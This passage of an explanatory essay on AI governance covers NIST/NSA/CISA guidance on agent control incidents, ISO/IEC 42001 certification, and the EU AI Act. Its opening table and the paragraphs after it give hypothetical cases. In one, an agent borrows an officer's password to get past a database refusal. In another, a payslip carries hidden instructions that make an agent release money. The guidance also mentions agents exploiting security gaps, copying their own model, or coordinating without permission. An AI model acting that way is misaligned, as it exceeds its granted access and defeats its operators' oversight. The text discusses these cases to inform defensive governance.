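| The applicants change, and the model behind the agent starts refusing good ones | A loss of control, through drift | Not a control incident, because the agent is doing what the bank told it to do, only badly |
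| A fraudster hides instructions in a payslip, and the agent releases money | A failure of security or resilience | Primarily a cybersecurity incident, because an attacker gave the instruction |
| The agent can't open a payroll database, so it uses an officer's password to finish its check | Hardly considered | A control incident, if the action is significant |
| The agent tries the password, and the database refuses it | Hardly considered | Probably a near-miss |

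The consultants worried most about a system that nobody could explain or answer for, while NIST and the two security agencies were concerned with one that does something its operator had tried to prevent. Their definition also connects the two senses of "control" that the earlier literature often confused. If an agent gets past the operator's controls, in the auditor's sense, the operator has lost some control in the ordinary sense. A loan model that has drifted badly is still a serious problem for a bank, but one that requires the older methods.

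NIST, NSA and CISA based their ten recommended practices on existing cybersecurity guidance and organized them into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They recommend that operators give an agent access only to what its task requires, run drills, and be able to block or terminate it quickly. Some of this advice would have been familiar in 2019. KPMG had recommended limits on access, and Breck and colleagues had wanted engineers to practice reverting to an earlier model.

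Operators should now design their security on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" mistakes in it, whereas in 2019 the assumed intruder was a person outside the company. They should also restrict the ways an agent might copy its own model, and limit communication between agents so that they can't coordinate without permission. After an incident, operators should check and strengthen the containment before letting the agent resume.

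The definition's weak point is the word "uninstructed". Suppose an officer tells the agent to get a customer's loan approved by five o'clock, whatever it takes, and the agent borrows the password. The officer never asked for that, but an agent could reasonably read the instruction as permission. This should probably still count as a control incident, because the definition covers implicit policies as well as written ones. The agencies also advise operators to give agents clear instructions about a task's scope and limits, which would prevent some of these disputes. A bank that never wrote down whose passwords its agent may use will have much more trouble deciding whether the agent or the officer broke the rules.

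## Which of its ideas entered ISO/IEC 42001?

A bank's customers can't see whether anyone follows its written rule about whose passwords its agent may use. An independent auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems that came out in December 2023, whereas NIST doesn't certify companies that use its framework. Like other management system standards, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, checks itself and improves, but it doesn't set a level of performance for any product.

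### A committee on AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a technical committee on information technology. In October 2017, its members voted unanimously to create a subcommittee on AI, SC 42. According to IEC (2017), they did so because more products were using AI, governments were taking an interest, and new regulation was possible. The founding resolution recommended that the subcommittee's first topics include trustworthiness and societal concerns.

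SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018 and set up a study group on trustworthiness. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020), the group's subjects included transparency, explainability, "controllability", robustness and bias. KPMG's *Controlling AI* and PwC's practical guide appeared more than a year later, so these subjects can't have come from them.

In May 2020 SC 42 published its first document on trustworthiness, TR 24028. It surveys ways to establish trust in AI, typical engineering pitfalls, and methods for assessing qualities such as reliability, safety and privacy. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements for an auditor to enforce.

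In October 2019, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 asked an advisory group, led by Jim MacFie of Canada, to make the case for a management system standard. It approved the project on 26 August 2020, with a Canadian editor, Marta Janczarski. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021) gives the purpose as allowing "3rd party certification and audit". That aim explains much of how ISO/IEC 42001 is structured, because auditors need records to inspect.

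### The cycle and the controls

ISO already had management system standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). The newer ones share clause numbers, titles, core definitions and a good deal of text. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023), a preview of ISO/IEC 42001, shows that it follows the same plan. For the bank with the loan model, the clauses would work like this:

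1. Context: the bank decides which of its activities the system covers and whose needs it has to consider.
2. Leadership: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
3. Planning: the bank decides what counts as an acceptable risk, assesses its AI systems and chooses controls. It also plans how to assess their effects on people and society.
4. Support: it provides money, trained staff and documents.
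5. Operation: it carries out the plans and the assessments.
6. Evaluation: it monitors the results, its internal auditors check whether staff follow the system, and top management reviews the findings.
7. Improvement: it corrects failures and their causes, then goes round again.

Annex A has 38 controls in nine groups, but the bank doesn't have to adopt them all. Jain (2026) explains in *ISO 42001 Controls* that the bank writes a "statement of applicability", in which it selects the controls that apply and must justify leaving out any others.

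| Group | What a lender might do |
|---|---|
| Policies | Check that its AI policy doesn't contradict its lending policy |
| Internal organisation | Name an owner for the loan model and let staff report concerns |
| Resources | List the data, software and skills the model depends on |
| Impact assessment | Work out what a wrong refusal does to an applicant |
| Life cycle | Set requirements, test the model, monitor it and keep event logs |
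| Data | Record where the data came from and check their quality |
| Information for interested parties | Tell applicants about the model and how to complain |
| Use | Stop the marketing department from using the model for something else |
| Third parties | Agree which duties belong to the bank and which to its suppliers |

The life-cycle group is the largest, with nine controls, according to The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*.

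The standard uses "control" in the auditor's sense, defining it as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", and a note adds that controls may not always have the intended effect. SC 42 dealt with the ability to direct and stop a system in a separate project on "controllability", which it approved in August 2021. SC 42 therefore separated two ideas that the consultancies had tended to blur, but a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about control in the auditor's sense.

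### What would the format have required anyway?

NIST published the comments it received, so its sources are fairly easy to trace. ISO's page for SC 42 shows that the committee's working documents require a user account. The public evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 is mostly lists of members, dates and a few comments.

Each country has one vote in SC 42, and companies take part through national "mirror committees". The standards body INCITS runs the American one and lists Accenture, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, NIST and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative among the participants. KPMG, PwC, Deloitte and EY are not on the list. The American committee's secretary is Michael Thieme of Accenture, who also co-edited SC 42's project on measuring how well machine-learning models classify things. So at least one of the big consultancies belongs to the committee, but the list doesn't show who attended while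 SC 42 was writing the standard, or what they asked for.

There is better evidence for EY, and it suggests that the firm's feedback did not enter the standard. EY's Canadian firm tried out a draft of the standard on a bank and found words such as "organization" and "bias" confusing. The Canadian mirror committee passed this on, but ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 could not work it into the standard, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024). In a later comment circulated by SC 42, Canada again warned that inconsistent terms cause confusion, and said that the arrival of ISO/IEC 42001 had made coordination more urgent.

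Six of the ideas that the enterprise literature promoted are in the standard, but each has a plausible source elsewhere:

| Idea | Already in ISO's management system standards? | Likely source of the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Defined responsibility | Yes, in a clause they share | The common format |
| Supplier control | Yes, in ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security |
| Event logs | Yes, in ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security |
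| Life-cycle governance | Partly | Software engineering |
| Data provenance | Not in this form | SC 42's own work on data quality, perhaps with help from *Datasheets for Datasets* |
| Impact assessment | Not in ISO/IEC 27001 | Canadian government practice and privacy law |

The test applied to the NIST framework does not prove a link to the business literature for any of the six ideas. The consultancies may have helped persuade companies that a standard was worth having, but that influence would barely show in the standard's text. Some ideas may also have reached the standard through NIST, since it cites the NIST framework in a note on the roles people play in an AI system's life cycle.

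Impact assessment is the most important addition. The standard requires a documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing a system's effects on individuals, groups and societies. Unlike a security standard or the 2011 banking guidance, this requirement directs attention to people such as refused applicants. Canada is the most likely source. Canadians led the work on the standard, and their federal government already had an Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool, which scores an automated system on its intended use, its risks and the steps taken to reduce them.

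### An auditor visits a lender

Suppose that the bank now buys its loan model from a vendor. The vendor keeps the formula secret and returns a probability of default for each applicant. A certification auditor might ask:

- Is the vendor's model on your list of AI systems, and how do you know that the list is complete?
- Who is responsible for the model, and who can suspend it?
- What did your impact assessment find about groups such as seasonal workers, and what did you do about it?
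- What did the vendor tell you about its training data and tests?
- Does the contract require the vendor to warn you before it changes the model?
- Can you show which version scored a particular applicant on 3 March?
- When did the model last miss one of your targets, and what did you change?

The auditor would want records as well as answers. In the earlier back-test, the bank expected between 136 and 184 defaults and got 210. If the bank's own rule calls for an investigation outside that range, the auditor can check that somebody opened one. Ignoring the result would be a "nonconformity", which the bank has to correct. But the bank chose the range. If the bank had decided that anything up to 250 was acceptable, the auditor could ask for its reasons, but the standard doesn't set a limit.

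In the Canadian trial, EY assessed ATB Financial, an Alberta bank that already had mature model risk management and three lines of defence. Both found it hardest to establish whether ATB knew about all its AI. Models could be in departments that don't usually build them, in open-source software, in vendors' products or inside ordinary business systems. ATB also struggled to ensure that suppliers developed AI responsibly, even with a policy on vendors' models, because a vendor may not agree to the controls a customer wants. A retailer will probably find this harder than a well-regulated bank did.

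ATB scored itself with the government's impact assessment tool before and after working through the draft standard, and its score for reducing risk went up. The Standards Council of Canada took this as a sign that certification might improve how companies manage AI risks. The evidence is weak because the trial covered one bank, had no comparison group and used a score that goes up when safeguards are in place. The results don't show whether any of ATB's models became better for customers.

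If the bank in the example passes, its certificate means its management system met the standard's requirements, within a stated scope, at the time of the audit. This is useful because a certified bank should have somebody watching the model and a way to act on complaints.

The certificate does not mean that the model is accurate, that it approves a fair share of seasonal workers or that its explanations are true. If a second bank bought the same model and set the same threshold but never applied for a certificate, it would refuse the same applicants. The certified bank is more likely to discover that a refusal was a mistake, but the certificate does not show how often such mistakes occur.

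The scope of a certificate also matters, because it can cover only part of an organization's AI. A bank could certify the team that runs its chatbot and leave out lending. When Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024, it named four services, though Amazon has many other AI products.

### Who has a certificate, and who checks the checkers?

There is no good public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports totals for 16 management system standards, including 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, but it does not cover ISO/IEC 42001.

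Some large AI developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* lists Anthropic, certified in January 2025, and IBM, certified for its Granite models. It also calls Anthropic's certificate the first of its kind, which is wrong if Amazon's came two months earlier. KPMG's Canadian firm announced its certification in August 2026 and described itself as among the first firms in the country to be certified.

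A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller "surveillance" audit each year, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*. Amazon passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. That could mean its system works well or the auditors weren't thorough, and an outsider can't tell which from the announcement.

Certifiers have an incentive to be lenient because the companies they inspect usually pay them. The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which a national body checks that a certifier is competent and impartial. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems to the general rules for certifiers. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes the standard's aim as supporting certifiers' competence, consistency and reliability. Amazon and Anthropic received their first certificates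 before these rules were published. Sartoretto (2025) reported in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* that Canada had its first accredited certifier, MHM Advisory, by September 2025.

### Why the European Union wanted something else

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including most systems used to assess people's creditworthiness. A company can show that it meets these requirements by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers, and they have the burden of proving otherwise.

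ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have this status. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards says that its goals and definitions are "not aligned" with the quality management system the Act requires. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the EU's research service, objected more broadly that existing ISO and IEC work tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It also wanted standards that deal with each product, and requirements precise enough to verify.

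The first objection is a little unfair, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess harm to individuals. The second is harder to answer. Under the Act, the vendor of the loan model has to choose suitable measures of accuracy and show that the model does well enough on them. An auditor can approve the vendor's management system without determining whether the model meets this requirement.

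In March 2026 CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, adopted ISO/IEC 42001 word for word as a European standard. This has limited significance because following an ordinary European standard does not create a presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. They have been drafting another standard, prEN 18286, for that purpose. An annex in ELOT's *prEN 18286*, the Greek standards body's copy of the draft, matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The law firm CMS concluded in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that most organisations could adapt their existing systems instead of rebuilding them.

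The new draft is also a process standard for managing a company, but the EU tied it to legal duties and asked for separate standards on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

### KPMG and the finished standards

In 2019, KPMG sold companies its own framework, which had four trust anchors. It now publishes a longer list of controls, *Deploying trustworthy AI*, which has ten "pillars" and which KPMG says it developed around ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act. KPMG's own influence on those three documents is hard to find.

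Much of the advice, such as keeping an inventory and ranking systems by risk, is familiar. The guide also recommends a plan for switching providers, which would help the bank if its vendor's model went wrong. KPMG calls the guide the first of its kind, which is generous because its British arm had produced a list of 106 AI controls with internal auditors in 2018.

The guide is free to read, and KPMG sells the work of fitting it to a particular company. The British edition, KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI* (2026), offers customised versions, training, help with putting the controls in place, and tests of whether they work. In Canada, KPMG (2026) calls itself "Client Zero" and uses its own certification to advertise help for others. The certification is at least a better credential than the 2019 surveys, because the firm has had to answer an auditor's questions itself.

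The Standards Council of Canada noted that a certifier would normally only assess a company, not help it to pass. In the trial, EY turned the draft's requirements into specific controls for ATB and then assessed the bank against them. Combining these roles was reasonable in an experiment, but it would be a poor way to issue certificates.

### The case for a process standard

ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation's documented processes rather than its AI systems, which leaves it open to criticism. Its defenders reasonably argue that nobody could write one performance test for every kind of AI. A 5% error rate might be excellent for a loan model, unimportant for a shop's recommendations and terrible for a system that controls a crane. The standard deliberately lets each organisation decide what level of performance is acceptable.

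The Canadian trial also shows that a test written for one type of system may need a good deal of rewriting for another. Alongside EY's assessment, the non-profit Responsible AI Institute used a separate scheme of about 100 questions to assess one of ATB's systems, which recommended products to customers. Some questions didn't apply to a recommender, and the required scores had to change because the system was low-risk.

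Test results also go out of date when a vendor updates its model, because they describe a version that the bank no longer uses. A working management system should detect the update, send the model for testing and record who approved it. The model-risk team in McKinsey's example didn't know that its bank had any machine-learning models, so better accuracy tests wouldn't have helped.

Certification may also help the "ethics owners" who struggled to be heard inside their companies. An employee can argue more strongly for a review when skipping it might lose the company its certificate, at least if customers care about the certificate. KPMG makes the related point that the difficulty now is turning AI policies into "repeatable decisions, controls and evidence" rather than writing another one.

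These arguments support having a process standard, but not relying on one alone. A company can follow an excellent procedure for deciding which risks to accept and still accept too many. The Standards Council of Canada compared its trial to the regulation of medical devices, where assurance depends on both the manufacturer's management system and the device. By the same principle, the bank should ask a vendor for its certificate and read the scope, then ask for the model's results on applicants like its own, and test the model on its own old loans before signing.
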